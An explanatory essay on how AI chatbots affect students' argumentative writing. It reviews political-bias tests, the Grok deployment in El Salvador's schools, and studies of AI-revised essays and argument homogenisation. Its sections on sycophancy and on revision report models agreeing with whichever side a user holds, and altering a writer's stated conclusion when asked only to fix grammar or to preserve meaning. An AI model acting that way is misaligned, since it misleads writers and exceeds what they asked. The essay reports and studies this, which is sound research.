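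The Indians wrote more like the Americans when they had AI suggestions. Some of the change was in content, such as a shift towards Western foods. But even when the Indians wrote about their own food and festivals, they tended to describe them as a Western outsider might. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

These texts were not arguments, and the experiment was small. But students use examples as evidence, and the same pull could affect the examples they choose and how they describe them. An Indian student arguing that schools should close for Diwali might explain the festival to imagined foreign readers instead of saying what it means to families at her school. Her teacher might not notice any loss of variety, because the two national groups became more alike only in comparison with each other, and a teacher in Delhi sees only Indian students' essays.

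### Developers testing their own models

Developers say they want their models to be even-handed. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should not volunteer political opinions and should be able to put each side's case in terms that side would recognise. To test this, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair took opposing political sides. One might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

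Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

OpenAI's test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), uses a question on each of about 100 topics, worded five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scores the responses from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on the angry ones, especially the liberal ones. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors,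 the worst of which had scored 0.138.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That is weak evidence about essays, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

One objection to both tests is that the companies were measuring their own products. Each company chose the topics, the definition of fairness and the grader, which was itself one of the models being tested. Anthropic has partly answered this objection. It published its prompts and code so that others can repeat the test, and it reported that two competitors' models scored higher than its own. It also tried GPT-5 as a grader, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% agreement among human graders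 in a similar test. But IssueBench suggests that models from different companies have similar leanings, so both graders could miss the same slant.

The definition of fairness can also affect a score. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this partly to GPT-5, which sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Running the test again would not settle whether such a pair shows equal treatment, because that depends on what fairness means.

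Anthropic also tested Claude with the system prompt from its own app, a set of standing instructions that tell the model to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. A company that builds a homework helper on Claude does not have to use those instructions, so the 94% figure may not apply to its product.

Outside researchers have used other methods, such as asking users to rate models. Political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers could make many of the models more neutral by slightly changing their instructions. User ratings avoid relying on a company to evaluate its own models, but they depend on where users think the political center is. Governments have views on that too. Fortune (2025) reports that AI companies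 face new purchasing rules from the Trump administration and complaints of bias that can threaten their business.

A chatbot can score high on Anthropic's test and still have the leanings found in IssueBench. In the healthcare example, the user has already chosen a side. If Daniel asks for a case for standardised tests, Ines asks for a case against them, and both get excellent essays, the chatbot has treated them equally. It could still favour one side when Farah asks it only to write about testing.

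### Agreeing with the student

A chatbot that gives everyone what they ask for may also agree with whatever each student already thinks, a drawback researchers call sycophancy. If Ines says that she wants tests abolished and asks what the chatbot thinks, it may agree with her, and then agree with Daniel that tests are fair. Preference training could encourage this, since raters may prefer answers that match their own opinions. OpenAI's test provides indirect evidence of sycophancy. Amplifying the user's slant was one of the three most common kinds of bias it found, although this happened mainly in response to emotional questions.

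Sycophancy would affect a class differently from a shared default opinion. On a five-point scale of support for testing, Ines might be at 1, Farah at 3 and Daniel at 5. If a chatbot with a balanced default moves each student a quarter of the way towards 3, they end up at 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and the gap between Ines and Daniel falls from 4 points to 3. A chatbot that agrees with everyone leaves the gap at 4 and gives each student more reasons to keep their view. The class stays divided, but students on the same side can still come to argue more alike. If five students want tests abolished and the chatbot gives them all the same three reasons, their essays will share those reasons as well as the conclusion.

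Writing for the side a student has chosen is not necessarily sycophantic, since a student preparing for a debate may want the best case for a view she rejects. In IssueBench, GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote favourably on 167 of the 212 issues when asked to, and unfavourably on 197 when asked to do that. The more strongly a model leaned to one side by default, the harder it was to get a text for the other. Models also tended to add a point for the side they weren't asked to argue. GPT-4o-mini usually did this on 77 issues when asked to write favourably. Röttger and colleagues treat such hedging as a mild failure to follow instructions, but a student who hadn't thought of a counterargument might be glad of it.

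Developers have to decide how far a chatbot should challenge its user. One character trait that Anthropic has trained into Claude is the belief that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". This may suit an adult who wants information about an election, but a writing tutor is supposed to ask Ines how parents would compare schools if there were no tests.

A model may also change a view that a writer has already stated. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) describes a study in which models rewrote social media posts on contested topics. The models consistently changed the direction of the posts, even when instructed to preserve the meaning.

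### Grok in El Salvador's schools

In most countries students choose their own chatbot, but El Salvador's government has chosen one for its schools. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced an agreement to bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools within two years (xAI, 2025). It promised over a million students tutoring that would follow the curriculum and adjust to each student's pace. Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan* reports that teachers would also use the technology to plan lessons and help with grading, and that officials said the plan could reduce inequality. If Grok helps with grading, any leaning it has could affect students' marks as well as their essays.

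By the following August, Musk was writing that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador" (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*). In September, President Nayib Bukele announced the results of a pilot in 171 public schools (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). Students in these schools had taken PISA for Schools, a reading, mathematics and science test that allows comparison with international results. Bukele said they had matched the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. He added that the programme had reached more than 1,000 schools and would be in every public school within 18 months.

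The results are not good evidence about Grok. Minero reports that the pilot had run for a little over a year and that the students took the test in June 2026, so the pilot began before xAI announced its agreement. The wider reform started with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). It also includes teacher training, new teaching materials, and AI tools from more than one supplier. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) reports that 1,198 students were tested and that Bukele himself has said the AI tutors do not deserve all the credit.

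The World Bank, which supports the reform, cautioned that the pilot could not show that the whole school system had reached those levels. The national results, published a few days later, were 346 points in mathematics, 366 in reading and 385 in science. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) reports gains of 3, 2 and 12 points since 2022, though it swaps the mathematics and science scores. The pilot schools may well have improved, but a comparison with similar schools outside the pilot would be better evidence than a comparison with Germany. Neither set of scores measures what students argue in essays or what they believe.

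Critics have objected to both the product and the company's power. *El Salvador to use Elon Musk’s Grok in public education*, a news report from the time of the announcement, says Grok was under investigation in France over alleged Holocaust denial. In *El Salvador*, an opinion piece for the Latin American news site NODAL, Jouli (2026) objects in her headline to digital education under the rules of a "new financial and technological aristocracy".

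Grok does not necessarily share Musk's politics. Grok-3-mini, the version in IssueBench, was closer on average to Democratic voters (a distance of 0.27) than to Republican ones (0.72), much like its competitors, and Grok 4 did well on Anthropic's test. But both tests were mainly about American politics, and neither covered a school tutor that answers Salvadoran students in Spanish.

The government may also want to influence the tutor's answers. Bukele has banned "inclusive language" as part of his education reform, while the models tested in IssueBench consistently wrote in favour of it, at least in English. If a student asks the tutor for help with an essay on the subject, the answer could follow the model's default or the government's policy, and the student couldn't easily tell which. Researchers with access to the school version could check which positions it favours using IssueBench,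 which Röttger and colleagues designed so that others could add issues and languages. They found that 250 templates per issue were enough, so testing 20 Salvadoran issues in neutral wording would take 5,000 requests.

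## An essay trial in which heavy AI users more often stayed neutral

Models wrote the texts scored in IssueBench, and no person accepted, altered or rejected them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an argument when a person is involved. They ran a trial in which people wrote new essays with or without a chatbot. In a separate study, they had three models revise essays that students had written before ChatGPT existed.

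### Does money lead to happiness?

The researchers recruited 100 American adults, all native English speakers, through Prolific and paid them $8 each to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They barred 45 people from using AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot to use as they liked. They asked this second group to work as they normally would, and suggested that anyone new to chatbots treat theirs as a writing partner.

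Many of the 55 hardly used the chatbot, so before analysing the results, Abdulhai and colleagues divided them into heavy users, who relied on it for their text, and light users, who asked it only for information or advice or ignored it. They did this using the chat transcripts, the finished essays and people's own estimates of their AI use. According to NBC News' *Using AI makes writing more bland, study finds*, heavy users were those who said AI had generated more than 40% of their text. The tests comparing heavy users with the control group cover 71 people, so if all 45 controls were included, there were about 26 heavy users and 29 light ones.

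GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each essay argued for the idea that money leads to happiness, argued against it or stayed neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group. This figure is a relative increase:

relative increase = (heavy users' share − control group's share) / control group's share

The 68.9% is a relative increase, not the share of heavy users' essays that were neutral. If 20% of the control essays had been neutral, the heavy users' share would have been about 34%, and if 40% had been, it would have been about 68%. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one in the trial (p = 0.017), but with so few heavy users, labelling a handful of essays differently could change the percentage a good deal. The labels are also debatable. One control essay says that money can lead to happiness for some people if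 they spend it on needs such as food and safety, which a judge could reasonably label as either a qualified yes or neutral.

Heavy users also cited experts and statistics more often, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience. The heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns.

Afterwards, heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the control group rated theirs, and much less in their own voice. Given the group sizes above, the reported tests correspond to a d of roughly 0.5 for creativity and 1.4 for voice. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays and said they had struggled about as much. Abdulhai and colleagues call this a "paradox of preferences". It may be less paradoxical given that participants were paid a flat fee to write for strangers, and so lost little if an essay didn't sound like them. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our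 Language*, an earlier version of the study with 50 users, also reported the loss of creativity and voice, though its abstract doesn't mention neutral essays.

### Who became a heavy user

The researchers randomly chose who could use the chatbot, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the chatbot write their essays, and they might have written neutral essays without it.

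Suppose 40% of people would write a neutral essay with or without AI. That would be 22 of the 55 people given a chatbot. If 16 of those 22 became heavy users, 62% of the 26 heavy users would write neutral essays, compared with 40% of the control group, even though the chatbot had changed nobody's position. But only 6 of the 29 light users, or 21%, would then write neutral essays. So if self-selection were the whole explanation, light users should have written neutral essays less often than the control group.

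The light users resembled the control group in how they rated their essays and where those essays fell on a map of embeddings. This is weak evidence against self-selection, because neither measure records stance directly and 29 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Comparing all 55 people with all 45 controls would avoid self-selection. It would probably show a smaller effect, since about half of the 55 barely used the chatbot, but the researchers could attribute any difference to access to the chatbot.

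Light use could still affect an argument. One light user asked the chatbot how money leads to happiness and got a list that included meeting basic needs, reducing stress, paying for experiences and gaining freedom. The participant then wrote an essay in their own words, arguing that money can lead to happiness for those same four reasons. Someone who measured only how much text came from the chatbot would miss that it had supplied much of the argument.

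### Eighty-six essays on self-driving cars

The revision study avoids the problem of self-selection because the researchers gave the same essays to every model. They used ArgRewrite-v2, a 2021 collection of essays on self-driving cars by 86 university students. Each student had written a first draft, received feedback from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, both with and without the expert's feedback. They could then compare a model's revisions with the student's own revisions in response to the same feedback.

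To measure the changes, the researchers turned every draft into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and reduced each list to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of items varies most. They plotted each draft as a point on a map and drew an arrow from the first draft to the revision. The arrow's length shows how much the essay changed, and its angle shows the direction of the change.

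Suppose Ines, Daniel and Farah revise their own essays, and their arrows are (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). The average is (0, 0) because the changes cancel out. A model then revises the same drafts, and its arrows are (0.5, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5). These average (0.5, 0.4), an arrow 0.64 long, because the changes are large and point roughly the same way. In the actual results, the students also made small changes in various directions, while all three models made larger ones in a common direction.

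Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as homogenisation, but essays, like students' opinions, stay as far apart as before if they all move equally far in the same direction. The essays about money are better evidence of lost variety, because the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster on the map while the control group's were spread widely.

The models also replaced more words than the students did. The researchers compared word counts before and after revision using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the 0-to-1 measure that IssueBench used to compare models' stances. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.476 for general revisions with feedback, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

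### A drift towards favouring the cars

Abdulhai and colleagues concluded from reading the revisions that the common direction was towards supporting self-driving cars. The arrows could not have established this, because embeddings capture an essay's topic much better than the side it takes.

One student opened her essay with a car crash that had injured friends on their way to a birthday celebration. Her first draft considered both sides and ended warily, saying that she enjoyed driving and would not buy a self-driving car. When she revised it herself, she argued more firmly against the cars, saying that society should not popularise them because they would make people less attentive and destroy jobs. In GPT-5-mini's general revision, the writer still would not buy one but now supported developing the cars and introducing them carefully, with more testing, regulation and public education.

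The models sometimes changed an essay's claim even when asked to revise its grammar. Another student had concluded that self-driving cars would do society more harm than good, and that time would be better spent improving ordinary cars and educating drivers. When GPT-5-mini revised the essay for grammar, it limited this conclusion to the near term and recommended continued testing of the cars. Thomas Juzek, a linguist who was not involved in the study, told NBC News that a user might think they were "just doing a simple language check".

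The grammar instruction was "Revise this essay for grammar", which doesn't forbid other changes. The instruction for a "minimal" edit was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, and it moved essays several times as far as the grammar instruction did. Adding the expert's feedback to the grammar instruction increased the average shift, measured with one embedding model, from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini, probably because the feedback called for more than corrections. A student who asks only for grammar therefore risks a smaller change than one who asks for a rewrite, but it's still worth checking the conclusion.

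Some of the published examples became less favourable to self-driving cars after AI revision. One enthusiastic student had written that the cars could eventually put an end to traffic accidents. GPT-5-mini's grammar revision weakened this to a claim that they could substantially reduce accidents, and described some people's worries as valid. When Claude Haiku expanded a sceptical essay, it made the case against the cars more dramatic, adding "catastrophic job losses" and a possible recession. GPT-5-mini often seems to have moved essays towards cautious acceptance, which would make a hostile essay more favourable and an enthusiastic one less so. But the researchers picked these examples to show a range of student voices, so the examples don't show how common each change was. Measuring that would require labelling the stance of all 86 essays before and after revision.

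### Signs of a writer taking a position

An essay can take a clear side and still contain few signs of the person arguing it. In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, including fox hunting, the lottery and Britain's relationship with the European Union. They counted stance markers, which are words and phrases that show how sure writers are or how they feel about a point, or that refer to the writers themselves. The students used about 19 markers per 500 words, and GPT-4 used about 6.

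| Stance marker | What it does | Example | Students, per 1,000 words | ChatGPT, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Makes a claim less certain | perhaps | 21.25 | 7.46 |
| Booster | Makes a claim more certain | inevitably | 9.88 | 3.05 |
| Attitude marker | Expresses a feeling about a point | surprisingly | 3.22 | 1.68 |
| Self-mention | Refers to the writer | I, my | 3.20 | 0.08 |
| All markers | | | 37.55 | 12.26 |

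These figures do not show that ChatGPT's essays were neutral, because a writer can take a side without using hedges, boosters or first-person pronouns. "Fox hunting is cruel and Parliament should ban it" has none of these markers, while a neutral sentence such as "Perhaps, in my view, both sides have a point" has several. ChatGPT used about a third as many hedges as the students, so its essays had fewer admissions of doubt. Jiang and Hyland found that ChatGPT's essays made considerably more unequivocal assertions.

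Self-mentions differ most, with 250 in the students' essays and 6 in ChatGPT's. Some of that gap may come from the prompt, which told ChatGPT to act as an expert in academic writing, and academic writers often avoid "I". For transport, the prompt asked for 16 persuasive essays at once without giving a question to answer. A student who pastes in an exact essay question might get a more committed essay. The results also describe essays written entirely by ChatGPT, not drafts that students had edited.

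More markers do not necessarily make a better essay. The students used them more often than researchers do in published articles, and Jiang and Hyland suggest that inexperience may have led the students to overuse them. They attribute ChatGPT's low counts to its training data and statistical methods, but did not test this. The students' ages are also unclear, because the accepted manuscript's abstract refers to A-level essays, which school pupils usually write at 17 or 18, while the published abstract calls the writers undergraduates.

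*Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when models rewrote personal narratives, they used the first person less and replaced explicit reasoning with more abstract interpretation. *CLEAR* (2025) found that arguments revised by AI tended to have a more neutral emotional tone and fewer premises (statements offered to support a claim). But a calm essay can still take an extreme position, so a neutral tone shouldn't count as evidence of a neutral stance.

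### Balance, or somebody else's view

The chatbot's neutrality may depend on whether the writer has already supplied an opinion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI made writers seem more opinionated. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. The researchers gave either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote its own paragraph for the person to edit.

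About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which came from AI. On scales of 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they had used AI. In a follow-up experiment, an instruction to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce how extreme writers seemed.

Both results make sense if chatbots tend to stay neutral when the user only asks a question, but argue more forcefully when the user gives them a side to defend. If Ines asked whether schools should use standardised tests, she might get a compromise, but if she said she wanted them abolished, she might get a stronger case than she would have made herself. The self-driving car essays don't fit this explanation neatly, because the models were revising complete drafts and still softened some of the conclusions. Length may be part of the reason, since a paragraph defending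 one proposition leaves little room for the other side, while a model revising a whole essay can add objections and conditions.

A chatbot's default stance can also vary by topic, as GPT-4o-mini's did in IssueBench. A chatbot could therefore encourage neutral answers about money and favourable ones about self-driving cars without tending towards neutrality in general.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the heavy users' essays didn't convey what the users thought. The trial can't establish this, because the researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions on money and happiness before they wrote. The participants' ratings of voice can't substitute for those opinions, since an essay can sound nothing like its author and still express the author's opinion. Asking only afterwards wouldn't be enough either, because writing with the chatbot might already have changed their opinions.

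Some people stay neutral because they have thought about the question. "Money leads to happiness up to a point" is a defensible claim, and it may be more accurate than a plain yes or no. One light user's neutral position was their own, since the draft they pasted in already weighed both sides and the chatbot mainly suggested clearer wording.

The two neutral heavy-user essays with published transcripts are harder to judge. One participant asked for ideas and received ten, including that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. They then requested an introduction arguing that people need some money but that money alone cannot bring true happiness. They may have recognised an opinion they already held, or picked the first reasonable thesis they saw. The other participant asked for an objective paragraph, a subjective one and a third that treated both fairly. When they then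 typed "Now reach a conclusion", the chatbot replied that the relationship between money and happiness was "multifaceted".

Both finished essays have similar conclusions and cite the same study, which found that happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. They overlap in these ways even though one writer chose a thesis and the other left that to the chatbot.

Writers often accept a position they did little to put into words. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In just over half of the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's merely to save work. Some may have felt that it expressed their existing view more clearly, while others may have come to agree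 with it as they read. A teacher could begin to distinguish these two possibilities by asking students to write down their position and main reason before they open the chatbot, and then to explain anything that changed.

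## How five AI models argued 195 newspaper debates

IssueBench showed that models from different companies usually take the same side, but people on the same side can have different reasons. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) also examined the reasons. They gave five models questions that several people had already answered in print, and counted how often each group repeated itself.

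### The debates and the essays

Most of the questions come from Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, in which several invited writers answered the same question. The researchers used 195 debates with 1,039 human essays, typically about 350 words long. To check longer writing, they added 61 forums from the magazine Boston Review, where commissioned writers reply to a lead essay. These forums contain 448 replies, typically 1,150 words each. The researchers left out questions whose answers change quickly with the news, because the human writers had often written years before the models did.

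GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 wrote 23,381 essays in total, in response to three kinds of request that a student could make. The simplest gave the model only the debate question and asked for one essay at a time. The second asked for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The third gave the model one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective.

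### Counting repeated arguments

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted one main argument and a list of sub-arguments from each essay. One of the researchers checked the extractions from 30 human essays and found that all 30 main arguments and all 134 sub-arguments were in the text, and that the model had left out no important reason.

Gemini 3 Flash then compared pairs of arguments within each debate and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. For example, two writers on overfishing both wanted people to eat species lower in the food chain, but one also called for regulation and more transparency, so their arguments overlapped strongly. An argument for carbon trading and an argument against it count as different, although their embeddings might well be close together.

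Kim and colleagues counted a pair as a match if it was labelled "equivalent" or "strongly overlapping". Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with each of them 93% of the time about whether a pair matched. It chose the same exact label as one researcher only 69% of the time, and as the other 63% of the time.

The unique rate is the share of arguments in a group that match no other argument in it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers compared groups using samples of the same size:

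U = (1/n) × Σ C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, m is the sample size, and d is the number of matches an argument has. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is 0 if b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that an argument has no match among the others in its sample, and the sum adds these chances for the whole group.

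The same essays look more varied when they are compared in smaller samples. Suppose five students write about standardised tests. Three argue that tests narrow teaching, and the other two each have an argument of their own. Among all five essays, two of the five arguments are unique, so the rate is 0.4. In samples of three, those two arguments are still always unique, but an essay with the shared argument also looks unique if neither of its matches is in the sample. The other two essays in the sample can be any of six pairs, and only one pair leaves out both matches, so the chance is 1/6. The average rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 3 × 1/6) / 5, or 0.5.

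### One answer about cleanliness

The researchers compared the main arguments of samples of up to five people with those of the five models. In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the Boston Review forums, the rates were 78.6% for people and 18.4% for the models, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that Americans should keep the habits that prevent disease but give up the pursuit of sterility, which the models attributed to social anxiety and marketing. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wanted better education about handwashing, blamed advertising for the obsession, or wrote about religious purification as a search for the sacred. The models' answer resembles the advice Ines's chatbot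 gave her, which was to keep standardised tests but combine them with coursework.

Across the New York Times debates, 77% of the models' main arguments matched at least one human argument on the same question, but the models kept repeating the same ones.

The 3.4% figure probably makes the models look more uniform than their individual essays were. Kim and colleagues had each model answer a question several times, then used one representative argument per model, taken from the essays that resembled each other most. If every model argued for moderation in 60% of its essays and for each of four other positions in 10%, all five representative arguments would be for moderation, and the unique rate would be 0. But if five students each took one essay at random, about 28% of their main arguments would be unique on average.

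The models may also have seen the old newspaper debates in training. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers looked separately at six Boston Review forums published from May 2025 to February 2026. In these forums, 84.0% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. The check is only partial because all six forums appeared after Gemini's training data ended, but most appeared before the training data for GPT and Claude ended.

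On the 97 yes-or-no questions, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4% of the models'. Few essays in either group were neutral (7.2% and 9.4%), so the models mostly took milder positions rather than neutral ones, unlike many of the heavy AI users who wrote about money and happiness. The stance labels are less reliable than the matches between arguments. One researcher checked 20 essays and agreed with the labeling model's exact label on 70% of them.

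### The reasons behind a shared claim

Essays that defend the same claim will naturally share some reasons. To allow for this, Kim and colleagues compared sub-arguments in 16 New York Times debates where at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. Among these essays, 41.0% of the human sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

Much of the repetition comes from arguments that are similar but not equivalent. When only equivalent arguments count as matches, the rates rise to 94.9% for the human essays and 60.6% for the models'. A teacher who regards "tests narrow the curriculum" and "tests push out the arts" as separate reasons would see more variety in the models' essays than the 9.1% figure suggests, though still less than in the human essays.

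The human reasons were also more concrete. One writer used Hurricane Sandy to show that the authorities had done too little to study and invest in flood protection, and another called for bicycle lanes physically separated from cars. The models more often wrote about general principles, or cited "research" without naming any studies. Ines's evidence about music lessons and Farah's about her brother are concrete in the same way as the human examples, and a chatbot could not supply either unless the student had mentioned it.

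The models' essays shared more reasons than human essays did, even when they took opposite sides of a question. In 26 debates with strong essays for and against, an average of 12.7% of the sub-arguments in a pair of opposing model essays matched, compared with 6.5% for opposing human essays. If the same happens in a class, two students can disagree about the answer and still discuss the same few considerations.

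The researchers also labelled what each paragraph did, such as stating a thesis, supporting it or making a proposal. The models usually opened with a thesis, supported it and ended with a proposal. After a supporting paragraph, they went straight to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people, who more often added further support. This result is less reliable, because two researchers who independently labelled 83 paragraphs gave the same roles to only 54.2%. Students might also structure their essays more like the models than newspaper contributors do, because teachers often ask students to state a thesis early.

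### Asking for variety

A student who gets a predictable answer can ask for different ones. In the cleanliness debate, this recovered some of the human arguments:

| Some of the main arguments | Human writers (of 9) | Models given only the question (of 5) | Models asked for variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hygiene that prevents disease, but stop pursuing sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Improve education about handwashing, and enforce it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
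| Social change and advertising created the obsession | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Peace comes from accepting that life is messy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The pursuit of sterility isolates people from each other | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows how many of the five models produced at least one essay making the argument. The arguments about handwashing and advertising appeared in essays from four models, but each of the more personal or cultural arguments appeared in essays from only one.

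Across all the New York Times debates, the unique rate within a model's set ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. The human rate, measured the same way, was 61.9%, so some models could produce at least as much variety as people. But a typical model's set included only 50–55% of the distinct main arguments people had made. All five models together covered 73.9% of those arguments, including 98.1% of the ones several people had made and 67.8% of the ones only one person had made.

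The human arguments that the models missed tended to be narrow or specific. No model's set of arguments included raising entrance fees to reduce crowding in national parks, or the idea that astrology appeals to people because the brain looks for patterns. Between 47.6% and 60.3% of the models' varied arguments matched a human one. People may make the other arguments too, since most debates had only about five writers.

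In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, all five models' sets of arguments included the claim that technology workers moving into government were a necessary corrective to failing public services, which no human contributor had said. The unique rate doesn't capture this overlap because it measures variety within a set, not between sets. If thirty students in a class request varied arguments and get similar lists, their essays will differ only if they choose different items.

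Models given personal perspectives still produced less varied arguments than people did. In the 16 debates with a shared main argument, the researchers gave the same model the perspectives of different human writers, and 18.4% of its sub-arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% for humans. When different models wrote from the same person's perspective, only 6.8% were unique. Students who bring their own claim to a chatbot may therefore get many of the same reasons as classmates who share that claim, even if they tell it about themselves.

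### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Bruce Maxwell, a computer science professor at Northeastern University, noticed a similar problem while marking exams in 2024. His online students lived in different parts of the country, but their answers shared phrases and even had commas in the same places, according to KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’*. He mentioned it to a former student, Liwei Jiang, who decided to investigate.

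*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. For the 25 models the paper describes in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese company produced an identical motto for a page about wealth and success.

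Language models choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely ones. Jiang and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 2.0 and used a method called min-p to filter out the least plausible words so that the text still made sense. Near-identical answers became rarer, but 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7 for similarity, and 61.2% above 0.8. In an example from KQED, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept naming a colourful toad in a story Ziggy or Pip, even at a high temperature.

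These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this using the original answers. Pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore came from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

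Schaeffer and colleagues also doubt that the temperature experiment shows much about randomness in general. Their earlier reanalysis of the min-p developers' data had found no gain in diversity from the method. In a new experiment, they reworded the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoided clichés. The answers spread out more on the embedding measures, but the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

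Neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI. In their test of 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human group might also favour that comparison.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids both problems with a simpler test. Parikh asked 105 models for single words, which he could compare exactly without embeddings. When asked to name a tree, the models said oak 95% of the time, while 31% of American undergraduates in an older study named oak first. Across 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. The comparison is rough, because the students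 listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first. The students were more predictable when asked for a country, with 66% naming their own, while the models spread their answers over several.

Models still often gave the same answer when asked for something unusual. In an earlier round with 44 models, asking for an unusual fruit produced more kinds of fruit than simply asking for a fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian. Similarly, the claim about technology workers may be an argument that models share when they avoid the obvious one.

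Parikh's models include GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are newer than the models that wrote the debate essays. In like-for-like comparisons, he found no overall trend across releases, with GPT models becoming more conventional and some recent Claude models becoming less so. A student who asks three chatbots for help may therefore still get three versions of the same answer, though choosing a tree is far simpler than choosing an argument.

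### Why separate models converge

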